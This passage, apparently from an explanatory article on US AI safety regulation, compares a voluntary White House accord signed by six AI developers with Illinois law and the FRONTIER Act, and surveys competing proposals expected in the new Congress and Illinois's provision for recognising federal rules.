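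The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump described it as "morally binding", NDTV Profit reported in *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026). A signatory that dismissed its auditor over inconvenient findings would break no law and owe no fine. Illinois, by contrast, can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

The accord also binds only the six companies that chose to sign it. Microsoft has its own safety framework but is not among them. A statute with size thresholds would automatically cover developers that grow large later, which the accord does not.

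Employees and the public gain little from the accord. A whistleblower statute that protects only reports of illegality would not cover a worker who revealed that her company had ignored the accord, because ignoring it breaks no law. The accord also lets companies keep an auditor's findings private, while Illinois and the FRONTIER Act require audit results to be published, with redactions.

The accord includes an external auditor, which Anthropic's 2025 proposal did not, and the government obtained it without a vote in Congress. But Google had already made three sets of voluntary disclosure promises when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card. Anthropic argued for a statute because companies could abandon such promises, and that argument applies just as well to a promise made at the White House.

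### The new Congress

If the outgoing Congress does not pass the FRONTIER Act before its term ends in early January, the bill will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Axios predicted in June that if Democrats won the House, their party's own framework would probably replace Trahan's bipartisan deal. Democrats did win the House, and Trahan's November revision looks like an attempt to keep her bill in contention.

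She will face several competing proposals. Crowell & Moring list a proposal by Senator Mark Warner for a federal process to test and verify models, and a bill by Ted Lieu that would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents. Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar have introduced a bill to ban the release of superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency exists. Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53, will enter the House in January and wants independently verified safety standards, fines and whistleblower protection. Anthropic sought only transparency in July 2025, which is now near the mild end of what members of Congress are proposing.

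It is also unclear which committee would lead. Lau and colleagues report that Hakeem Jeffries, the expected Speaker, had not ruled out a special panel on AI, but some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against one to protect their own authority.

Illinois has prepared for a possible federal law. Morrison Foerster explains that state officials must publish a list of federal rules at least as strict as Illinois's own on incident reports, risk mitigation and audits. A developer that meets a listed rule can satisfy the matching state requirement. If Congress passed a strong law that left state law in place, developers could therefore avoid some duplicate work in Illinois without weakening the state's protections. No federal rule qualifies yet, and the Illinois and New York laws take effect just before the new Congress meets.
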